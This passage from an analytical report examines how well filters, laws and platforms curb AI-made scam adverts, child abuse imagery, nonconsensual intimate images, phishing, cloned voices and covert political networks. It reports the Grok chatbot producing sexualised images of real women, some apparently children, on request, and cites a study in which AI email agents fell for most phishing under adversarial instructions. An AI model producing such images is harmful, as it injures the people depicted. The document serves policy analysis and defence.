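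### Who should pay?

The case for charging platforms is strongest for advertising, where they profit from the harmful material and can inspect it first.

Making platforms repay victims would change which adverts they are willing to run. Suppose an advert earns a platform $1,000 whether it is honest or not, and a scam costs its victims $10,000. A profit-maximizing platform with no liability will run every advert. If it has to repay all the losses, it loses money on average by running any advert with more than a 10% chance of being a scam. If only half the losses lead to successful claims, the threshold rises to 20%. But the platform could ignore the sales honest advertisers lose when it blocks them, and so become too cautious.

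Taiwan used fines instead. It required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. In the company's tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, but Meta's system then showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries. One country can therefore make a platform pay for better filtering while people elsewhere see more scam adverts.

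Advertisers could pay for their own identity checks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. The average victim in the Scam Empire files lost about $8,600, enough to pay for 430 checks at $20 each. A one-off $20 charge would inconvenience someone advertising a village fair, but less than losing a day's sales to a mistaken block would.

Charging AI developers is harder to justify for fraud in general, because people can make scam adverts without AI or with an open-weight model whose developer can't control how it is used. Developers should at least pay for detectors that recognise their own watermarks, since only they have the keys. Sometimes the developer and the platform are the same company. When Jeff Horwitz of Reuters placed test adverts promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's advertising system offered ten AI-made variants, including one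 that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Public money makes most sense for tools that many services share. Taiwan's government built a portal where citizens can report fraud and an AI system that scans adverts on Meta's platform. Governments could also fund fingerprint lists that small forums cannot afford to maintain. But paying for Meta's ordinary advertising checks would subsidise a very profitable company. A state that scans adverts for fraud could also later scan political posts for dissent.

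## How well does filtering work against AI-made sexual images?

Shared fingerprint lists already exist for sexual images of children. Sharing these images is a crime almost everywhere, and US law now also prohibits publishing real or AI-made intimate images of adults without their consent. The rules are clear and almost every kind of gatekeeper has tried to enforce them, so sexual images should be among the easier targets for screening.

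### Lists of known child abuse images

US companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, a reporting system run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law does not require companies to look for the material, but many do, usually starting with hash matching, which compares each upload's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

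NCMEC's analysts view a file at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list. When someone uploads a listed file to a participating service, the company can remove it and report the account. NCMEC then tries to work out where the offence happened and passes the report to the police there. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list held 12.1 million fingerprints at the end of 2025, and companies sent 21.2 million of that year's 21.3 million reports.

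The method suits this material because offenders repeatedly share the same files. About 62% of the images and videos that companies reported in 2025 were repeats. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years, so a few entries on the list can block many uploads.

Coverage is less consistent. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only 78 receive its list. Some of the others may use another list, such as the one kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down. Five companies sent over three-quarters of the reports. NCMEC can also send a notice to a service that has missed an image. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images or videos.

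### Images that are on no list

Hash matching doesn't detect newly generated images, so how much they weaken it depends on how much of the material in circulation is new.

The IWF found 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF's *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026) reports that AI-made videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Yet IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a rise of only 14% in images and videos together in 2025, to 8,029. If these counts are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third that year before rising again. Some of these changes may reflect where the analysts looked.

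AI-made material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The IWF confirmed abuse imagery in 312,030 reports in 2025, according to its *EU Failure on Child Safety*. That year, 491 reports contained realistic AI-made material, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. That is about 0.16% of the confirmed reports, although one report can cover many images.

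The true share is probably higher, because a realistic generated image can pass for a photograph. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark a file as AI-made when they report it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page says they marked about 11,000 files by the end of 2025, while its own staff identified more than 158,000 over roughly the same period. Companies either did not recognise most of the AI-made files or did not mark them. But they had reported most of those files, which matters more for removing abuse imagery than knowing that it was AI-made.

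A fingerprint list can also help before a new image exists, and NCMEC's breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025 shows why. All the figures are rounded minimums.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse images that Amazon found in AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Someone using an AI tool on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
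| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| Someone uploading a file and asking an AI tool for abuse imagery | 30,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Someone generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |

Excluding reports about training data and unclear cases, about 95% of the reports concern someone giving an AI tool an existing file. If the file is already known, hash matching can catch it when it is uploaded, but the image the tool produces from it would not be on any list. Only the company that hosts the tool can make that check, and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids it. People who generate abuse images from text alone on their own computers would rarely appear in these figures.

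### Two gaps in EU law

The EU has twice left companies without a clear legal basis for scanning private messages, and these gaps offer a rough test of how much scanning helps. EU privacy rules generally forbid services from monitoring messages without users' consent. In December 2020, those rules began to cover online messaging services before lawmakers had agreed on an exemption for detecting child abuse.

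Reports about the EU then fell by about 58% until the exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The IWF says the fall took 18 weeks. *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026), by Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, gives the same 58% but over "a single year". The shorter period fits better, because Thorn also says the gap lasted only about seven months.

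Many companies kept scanning and accepted the legal risk, but others stopped, including Facebook, which sent most of the world's reports at the time. Reports from users did not make up the difference, so software must have been finding a large share of the material that reached the police.

The second gap began when the exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had warned of a "drastic" fall in reports. This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service.

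The expected fall did not happen, at least in Germany. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, published figures that the BKA and the government had supplied by late June. Reports from NCMEC had dropped slightly but still exceeded 500 a day. The BKA had received about 560 a day in 2024, so a 58% fall would have left roughly 240. The BKA said the numbers often fluctuate and that it could not yet see a concrete link with the lapse.

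| | Earlier gap | 2026 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2020 | 3 April 2026 |
| Lasted | About seven months | 17 weeks |
| What large companies did | Some stopped scanning, including Facebook | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap continued |
| What happened to reports | Fell by 58% across the EU | Fell slightly in Germany by late June |

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the number of reports depends on a few large companies. Three months of German data cannot establish Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary. The companies may have accepted the risk because they expected lawmakers to restore the exemption soon. A smaller service might have stopped scanning because it could not afford a lawsuit, and because five companies send most of the reports, nobody would notice its absence in the national total.

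Lawmakers restored the exemption from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028. CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that it no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages. The European Parliament had added that exclusion on 9 July, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Companies may still look for known files, new images and grooming, in which an adult befriends a child for sexual purposes.

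### How much is a report worth?

The 1.1 million reports from Amazon show why the number of reports should not be treated as a measure of harm. In July 2025 the New York Times described a flood of AI-made abuse images, based partly on 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-made material. Amazon's software had compared AI training data with fingerprints of known abuse images. The company said it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". The reports included neither the files nor their fingerprints, so the police could not act on them.

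Changes in the law can also raise the number of reports. Reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158% in 2025, after a 2024 US law required companies to report such cases. NCMEC says the law affected the increase, so the increase cannot all be new abuse.

German figures give some idea of how many reports are useful. The BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner for child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said that it passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities and that 75% of leads identify a suspect. One case may combine several reports, so more than 16,000 reports may have been useful.

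The software's error rate could be well below half, although critics such as the German MP Donata Vogtschmidt, whom Meister quotes, call the irrelevant half of the reports false. Some of those reports surely are false, but others may be irrelevant because German and American law differ, or because they contain too little information to show a crime even though the software was right.

In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. One of these may lead the police to a child who is being abused now, while a thousand other reports repeat a picture the police have already seen. Low-value reports do harm if officers have to sort through them before they reach the urgent ones.

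The IWF points out that a fall in reports does not mean a fall in abuse and, by the same reasoning, a rise does not mean that screening prevents more of it. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how many children police found because of scanning, and how many times people would otherwise have viewed the images. The IWF's and NCMEC's totals show neither number.

### The privacy objection

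The Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, urged the EU in May to drop plans to scan messages without requiring any suspicion of the senders, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Vogtschmidt adds that false reports can intrude on the intimate lives of minors, whom scanning is meant to protect.

The IWF replies that hash matching is not surveillance of what people write. The software only checks for known abuse images, and no person looks at a message unless the software flags it. For encrypted services, the IWF favours "upload prevention", a form of client-side scanning. It says legal limits and independent oversight prevent governments from using the tools against their critics. That reasonably describes how trusted organisations run the lists today, but it depends on future governments keeping those limits.

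Generated images make this dispute harder to settle, because the least intrusive tool cannot find them. A classifier can, but it has to analyze every private picture it receives. Suppose people send a billion pictures, 10,000 of them illegal, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It would find 9,000 illegal pictures and flag about a million lawful ones, including family photographs and pictures that teenagers took of themselves.

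Before the exemption lapsed, the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images, while the Commission and the member states wanted it to cover new material and grooming as well. Thorn objects that limiting scanning to known images would miss the fastest-growing threats. Both sides have a case. Strictly matching images against a carefully checked list seems a modest intrusion for a large benefit. The case for using classifiers in private messages depends on their error rates. At an error rate of 0.1%, the companies would need an enormous number of reviewers to avoid accusing innocent people.

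### A deadline for intimate images of adults

Platforms can rarely tell from the image alone whether a sexual image of an adult breaks the rules, because the person shown may have consented. The US Take It Down Act therefore relies on that person to complain. Its requirements for platforms have applied since 19 May 2026.

According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a removal request must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that the person shown did not consent. A platform then has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image and any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and the maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

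This procedure uses information that no filter has, but the deadline starts only when someone complains, so removal often comes too late to prevent the early views. The duty to remove copies also covers only identical ones, which is a serious weakness against AI. If someone generates 20 different images of the same woman, her report of one does not oblige the platform under the Act to remove the others. Orrick adds that it is unclear how hard a platform must look even for identical copies. The firm advises its readers to go beyond the minimum by using perceptual fingerprints that can recognise altered copies and software that blocks such images before anyone complains.

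Enforcement began quickly. The agency wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline and opened a complaints website on the day of the deadline, according to an FTC (2026) announcement. The next day it sent warning letters to a dozen companies it did not name. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced the arrest of two people for breaking the Act. Orrick's mid-June account mentions no fine against a platform.

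The main objection to the Act is that it will lead platforms to remove lawful content. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before it passed that people would use it against journalism, satire and consensual pornography. Platforms can be fined for leaving an image up, but the Act protects them when they remove a lawful one in good faith. Unlike US copyright law, it provides no procedure for the person who posted something to contest its removal. The new website takes complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make them, but neither category covers people whose lawful images were removed.

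The earlier formula for a removal threshold, *C*/(*C* + *H*), shows how strong the pressure to remove images could be. Suppose a lawful post is worth $5 to a platform. If every violation cost the full $53,088, the platform should remove any reported image with more than a 0.01% chance of breaking the Act. If only one violation in a thousand drew that penalty, the threshold would be about 9%. Both thresholds are far below the certainty a court would want, though wrongly removing a lawful nude usually does much less harm than leaving a fake one online. The objection to such low thresholds is stronger for news and satire, where a false complaint can silence someone when it matters.

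### Fingerprints from the victims

Victims can also act before an image spreads. StopNCII, a service from the British charity SWGfL, lets adults create a fingerprint of an intimate image on their own phone or computer. The image never leaves the device, but participating platforms receive the fingerprint and can block matching uploads.

NCMEC offers a similar service, Take It Down, for images taken before someone turned 18. It is separate from the Act of the same name. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions about 273,000 images and videos. In Britain, children can use Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. Report Remove received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked the images, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. People may have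 altered some of these images without AI.

These lists work better against a threatened leak than against a deepfake. A woman whose former partner threatens to post a real picture often has a copy, so she can register it in advance. The victim of a deepfake usually has nothing to register until the fake appears. The list can then stop copies on participating services, but not new versions.

Someone could also register a lawful picture to suppress it, because the organisation that keeps the list never sees the image. A platform can limit that risk by having a reviewer look at the first match, but the reviewer still has to take the victim's word about consent.

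### Stopping the tools

Anyone can make unlimited fake nudes, but most people who make them rely on ready-made "nudify" tools, which produce a nude from an ordinary photograph of a person. Gatekeepers can make those tools harder to find and pay for. This matters especially in schools, because NCMEC often finds that the offender is a classmate. In Thorn's research, one in eight teenagers knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake image. A teenager who would have found an app through an advert is unlikely to set up an open-weight model instead if the advert never appears.

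Meta removed more than 344,000 adverts for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, or about 3,700 a day. It also sent legal demands to 46 companies that had advertised such apps. Meta's reviewers and software can therefore recognise many of these adverts, but Meta does not say how many they missed or how many people saw the adverts before it removed them. The volume of adverts also suggests that advertisers found it worthwhile to keep trying.

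In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 nudify apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies removed some of them after the investigation. Screening should be easier for app stores than for an advertising network, because they inspect each app before listing it. But an app can describe itself as an ordinary photo editor, so reviewers have to test what it does as well as read its description.

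Web hosts have been even slower to act. Indicator examined 85 nudify websites in July 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them. Other firms could replace these two, but probably at a higher price or with worse service.

Payment firms have more leverage over sellers of tools for making fake nudes, who want money, than over people who share the images out of malice. In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 US states and territories asked payment companies to stop serving these sellers. Sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, but many customers may not follow them, just as customers of the cyberattack service VDOS did not. This approach doesn't work against tools that are free or sold under an innocent-sounding merchant name.

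Losing a supplier can sometimes shut a site down for good. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn, data loss made it impossible to continue, and the site would not relaunch.

The closure of MrDeepFakes removed a large public collection and a forum where people exchanged techniques and commissioned fakes. It did not remove the tools or the copies that members had saved, and members could move to Telegram or another site. Research on other communities suggests that many casual members would not have followed, but a smaller group of dedicated makers can still do great harm to the people they target. The closure also would not have affected a schoolboy with a nudify app. British children reported more suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though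 those reports concern different victims from the mostly celebrity victims on MrDeepFakes.

### Grok and X

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total may include images whose subjects had agreed, but even a fraction of it would mean a very large number of victims.

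xAI owned both Grok and X, so it did not have the usual excuses for missing an image. It had the original photograph, the request, the generated image and the account that would publish it, while a separate generator and platform would each have had only part of this information. It could tell that the image was AI-made without a watermark. A request to undress a stranger who had posted a holiday picture was also strong evidence that she had not agreed.

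X was slow to filter sexual images made with Grok. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This gave X the users' payment details but still let them make the images. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Reporters then found they could still make such images with the separate Grok app.

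Owning both Grok and X therefore gave the company better information but removed an independent check, because the same management decided what Grok would generate and what X would carry. A separate owner of X could have blocked Grok's account or demanded better safeguards.

Apple and Google could have put pressure on X by removing X and Grok from their app stores, as three US senators asked, but both companies kept the apps. Removing X would have punished hundreds of millions of users who had made no such images, so removal is a poor way to target one feature of a very popular service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations into X.

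The platform duties in the Take It Down Act took effect four months too late to help these victims. Even with those duties in force, each woman would have had to find and report the images, then wait up to two days for their removal, while users could request new ones within seconds. When a platform's own chatbot makes the images, refusing the request is faster and more reliable than removing the images afterward.

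Judging by NCMEC's figures, xAI's reporting also seems to have been weak. More than half of the reports xAI sent in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened, as did more than half of those from 11 other companies. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

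## How well does filtering work against fraud and political manipulation?

A fake sexual image harms the person it shows as soon as other people see it. A phishing email does no harm until the recipient acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the email provider can inspect the link or attachment that makes it dangerous. Political propaganda doesn't need a link or attachment, because it works if people believe it.

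### Phishing email

Phishing filters check an email's sender details, links, content, writing style and headers (a technical record of the message's route), according to *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (Lee, 2025). A language model can remove the flaws in an email's content and style, but it cannot give the sender a good reputation.

Suppose a fraudster emails a bank's customers in the bank's name. Banks generally publish a list of the servers that send their email and sign their messages with a secret key, so an email provider can usually tell when someone else uses the bank's address. The fraudster can pass both checks by registering a similar domain, but that domain will be a few days old and have no record of sending wanted mail. The provider can also open an attachment on an isolated computer to see what it does, and notice that thousands of customers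 have received the same link within an hour.

These signals limit how much fraudsters gain from good prose. Suppose 1% of a company's email from unfamiliar senders is phishing. Clumsy wording is ten times as common in phishing as in honest email, a link to a week-old website is 50 times as common, and a reply address that differs from the sender's is ten times as common. If the signals are independent, an email with all three is 98% likely to be phishing. If every fraudster uses AI to fix the wording, clumsiness is no longer a useful clue, but an email with the other two signals is still 83% likely to be phishing. That is enough to send it to the spam folder, though perhaps not enough to delete it.

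For *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave ten detectors only the wording of messages, some written by people and some by AI models. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written messages. The table shows five of them.

| Detector | Score on human-written messages | Score on AI-written messages |
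|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The results also depended on which model wrote the emails. When only the model changed, SecureNet scored 0.64 on Llama's emails and 0.19 on Claude's.

Part of the reason is that AI changes honest email too. In the human-written messages, phishing used persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority more than honest email did. This difference almost disappeared in the AI-written messages, because AI made the honest ones more persuasive as well, often by a larger amount. A filter trained to treat persuasive language as a sign of fraud may therefore miss phishing and flag a shop's AI-written newsletter. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) similarly reports that AI-written phishing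 shares more vocabulary with legitimate email than older phishing does.

These results probably exaggerate how much AI-written phishing reaches people, because Chen and colleagues left out how messages are delivered. In normal use, SpamAssassin and Rspamd also check the sender and consult blocklists. But *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which complete filters, such as Gmail's and Proofpoint's, became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the emails.

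*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that its filter was effective against AI-written phishing, but the evidence is weak. The test used only 88 such emails. The researchers had generated about 300 with ChatGPT and Llama but discarded most of them as unconvincing, partly because the models' safeguards made it hard to get realistic ones, a difficulty that a fraudster with an uncensored model would not have.

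Filtering is weakest when a message contains nothing to inspect except words. For example, a fraudster who takes over a supplier's email account can ask a customer to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The email comes from a sender with a good reputation and may contain no link or attachment. The customer's best protection is to call the supplier on a number the customer already has.

A company could instead have a language model read each message and decide whether to trust it. How well this works depends heavily on the model's instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that AI email agents failed on more than 97% of phishing attempts under the worst instructions, which the researchers had designed to expose weaknesses. By comparison, about 9% to 20% of people fall for the message in simulated attacks.

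### Adverts with faked celebrities

Meta removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. The 92% does not measure the share of all scam adverts on Meta's services that its filter caught.

| If Meta missed this many scam adverts | Recall would be |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 94% |
| 159 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 14% |

Meta's two figures could both be true in every row. The 92% would rise if users stopped reporting scams, and the 159 million would rise if fraudsters submitted more adverts.

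A platform can find nearly all the fake accounts it acts on before users report them and still have many left. Meta told the UK Parliament that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its software had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Yet in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report, Meta estimates that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter, up from 4% in the previous one. If two billion people use Facebook on a typical day, that is about 100 million fake accounts.

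Even the counts can be unreliable. In the same report, Meta says it removed more than 23,000 adverts in Germany for misinformation and a few related violations, but only "over 21,000" there for any reason. The second number should include the first, so at least one is probably wrong.

Counting adverts also gives one that nobody saw the same weight as one with a huge audience. In 2025, Meta's Oversight Board considered a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting a gambling app. People had viewed the advert more than 600,000 times and reported it more than 50 times, according to *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*. Meta left it up despite the reports. The Board concluded that Meta was probably allowing a significant amount of scam content and that its reviewers lacked the authority to enforce the rule against such deepfakes.

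Adverts should be easier to filter than ordinary posts, because Meta holds each one for 24 hours while its software and reviewers check the advert and the page it links to. Fraudsters get round this by cloaking, which means showing reviewers a harmless page and everyone else a different one. In February 2026, Meta sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam over faked celebrity endorsements (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining deepfake*), and some of them had used cloaking.

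The best evidence that Meta's filtering has helped comes from the celebrities fraudsters impersonate most. Meta now uses face matching to protect more than 500,000 public figures, and says this more than doubled its detection of fraudulent adverts in tests. User reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). But fraudsters increasingly pose as doctors, soldiers, aid workers and local financial advisers. Many of these people have no registered face to match, and an AI-generated doctor may not be based on a real person.

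Suppose fraudsters run 1,000 scam adverts and 600 of them show protected celebrities. If Meta stops 80% of the celebrity adverts, 520 adverts remain, a fall of 48%. If the fraudsters replace half of the 480 blocked adverts with adverts showing invented doctors, 760 remain, a fall of 24%. The harm might fall by more than 24%, because people may be less willing to trust an unfamiliar doctor.

### The accounts behind the scams

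Some fraud networks are easier to recognise from their accounts than from what they post. Meta removed more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing. It believes somebody was storing them until they looked old enough to be trustworthy. One clue was the names, which software had apparently generated without regard for Hindi spelling, so some were unpronounceable.

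Another network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages and used AI-made religious, political and celebrity images to attract comments. Its operators told people who responded that they had won a prize, then asked them to pay a fee. Most viewers probably took the images for ordinary junk and had no reason to report them. Meta's evidence included coded strings in the posts and a few devices connected to a very large number of accounts.

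Meta also relies on information from other organisations. For example, a centre that coordinates work on fraud against older people gave it email addresses that led it to a network of more than 2,000 accounts. In May 2026 Meta removed over 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups in a joint operation with police and other companies. Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and Thai police arrested 63 people. Scammers should find joint action like this harder to evade than the removal of an account, though Meta acknowledges that scam centres under pressure in South-East Asia seem to be moving elsewhere.

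### What the loss figures can show

Rijo reports that the FBI attributed $893 million of reported losses in 2025 to AI-linked fraud, and that the Federal Trade Commission found Americans lost $2.1 billion to scams on social media that year. The two figures may overlap, because losses from a faked celebrity advert on Facebook could count towards both. Both leave out victims who never complained, and the FBI's figure depends on somebody recognising that the fraudster used AI.

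Chen and colleagues cite a much smaller figure for phishing that involved language models, $10.3 million in 2025. This figure does not prove that email filters stop nearly all such phishing, because victims usually cannot tell whether AI wrote an email, and a stolen password may lead to a theft that is recorded as another type of crime.

None of these figures measures how much money filtering saved. Losses could rise even as filters improve if fraudsters make more attempts, or fall because banks block more payments. A platform could measure the benefit more directly by introducing a stricter filter in randomly chosen regions first and comparing reported losses there with those elsewhere, although a platform that earns money from scam adverts might not want to publish the result.

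### Cloned voices on the phone

A fraudster can copy someone's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, then call a relative and ask for money. Scams by phone call and text message are as common in the United States as those on social media, email and messaging apps, according to a 2026 Gallup survey that Meta helped fund. The survey does not show how many phone scams use cloned voices.

American phone companies check a caller's number rather than their voice. The company where a call starts can attach a digital signature that records how confident it is that the caller has the right to use that number. The company that delivers the call can check the signature to decide whether to block the call or display a warning. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but a fraudster who calls from their own number can pass the check while imitating anyone's voice.

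The check also relies on the phone company that first handles a call to be careful. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The company that first handled those calls had given them the highest confidence rating.

Unusual call volumes can expose a campaign like that one, but not a single call from a scammer posing as a daughter who has had an accident. To catch that call, the phone company would have to analyse private conversations as they happen, and false alarms would be a serious problem even with a very good detector. If one call in 100,000 uses a cloned voice for fraud, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest calls would produce about 100 false alarms for each fraud it caught.

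Software that listens for suspicious requests instead of a synthetic voice would also take time to detect a scam. In the AI-written phone scams that Chen and colleagues studied, one technique, offering the victim help or favours, scored 0.24 in the caller's first turn and 0.61 by the sixth. By then, the victim may already trust the caller. Hanging up and calling the relative back is more reliable than either kind of software, and a bank can still delay the payment.

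### Covert political networks

Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. It removes these networks because they deceive people, regardless of what they post. Every such network described in Meta's August 2026 threat report used generative AI in some way, from making a few profile photographs to automatically producing text, pictures and video. Meta says AI use was much less common in these networks a year earlier.

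The table shows the audiences of seven of these networks when Meta removed them. The Facebook numbers are for followers of the networks' Pages.

| Origin and target | Facebook followers | Instagram followers | Spending on Meta adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, targeting France and seven African countries | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israel, targeting France, Britain, Iran and others | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
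| Iran, targeting mainly Azerbaijan | 23,600 | 77,200 | Not given |
| Russia, targeting Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | Not given | $27,600 |
| Russia, targeting Armenia's election | 9,600 | 10,400 | Not given |
| Russia, targeting Hungary's election | 15,200 | Not given | $1,400 |
| Russia, targeting mainly France | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

The last network invented a think tank with AI-generated analysts who spoke on video, and spent about $16 on adverts for each follower. An Iranian network aimed at Americans did somewhat better, attracting thousands of followers with four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

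Followers are a poor measure of influence. Some may be fake, since the Israeli network ran automated accounts to make its main ones look popular. Others may never have seen a post, and people who did not follow a Page may have seen its adverts. The table also leaves out any networks that hid well enough for Meta to miss them. Even so, most of these operations did not gain large audiences by producing more convincing content with AI.

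In 2025, Meta removed an Iranian network in which accounts posing as political scientists created posts and other accounts spread them. Meta says it removed the network before it had built a real audience. It also removed a Pakistani network that used AI to choose its targets, make realistic videos and write in several languages.

Meta found the networks in its August report through behaviour, technical evidence and links between accounts. AI can write a different biography for each account, but somebody still has to register the accounts, connect to them from somewhere, pay for adverts and coordinate the posts. For example, some accounts in a Ukrainian and Bulgarian network posted identical material in very quick succession, and two Russian campaigns had used the same contractor.

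Content can be a poor clue to manipulation because much of it is genuine. One Russian campaign promoted real Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative, while running surveys on whether Americans viewed him positively. A filter for falsehoods or AI-made text would have had nothing to detect in those articles, because the deception was in who was promoting them.

AI developers sometimes have evidence that a platform lacks. Meta found the network with the fake think tank after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta still considers its behavioural methods effective, but warns that they may not remain so as AI agents become able to run more of an operation themselves.

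### When one person posts one fake

Looking for coordinated accounts does not help when an ordinary user posts a single fake video. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a clip that appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and one other person reported it. Meta's systems did not prioritize the reports, and no human reviewed the video, even after both people appealed.

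Meta did not examine an AI video faking a UK politician's views on immigration until the Oversight Board asked about it, and then decided to leave it up without an AI label. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the company interpreted the video as a claim about some refugees, not all, and thought it was meant as comedy. On 17 September 2026, ten months after the video appeared, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

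In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a majority found that the clip should be removed as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. If it had not been hateful, the majority would have left it online with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority thought the clip attacked the councillor's supposed views rather than refugees, and another would have removed it as misinformation because Meta applies so few labels in practice. Even a perfect deepfake detector would therefore not have determined whether the clip should be removed.

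Meta's rules were also the main obstacle in a second case that the Board decided that day. Somebody had used AI to make a video mocking a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better menstrual health education. It showed her exercising absurdly and eating unhealthy food. The video was part of a series, some of which had received tens of millions of views on Meta's platforms and elsewhere. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company's ban on unwanted manipulated images did not cover made-up actions. The Board ordered the video removed as bullying.

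The Board called Meta's protections against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*. The Board's 12 recommendations include using the high-risk label more widely, showing labelled posts lower in people's feeds, and punishing accounts that repeatedly share misleading AI content.

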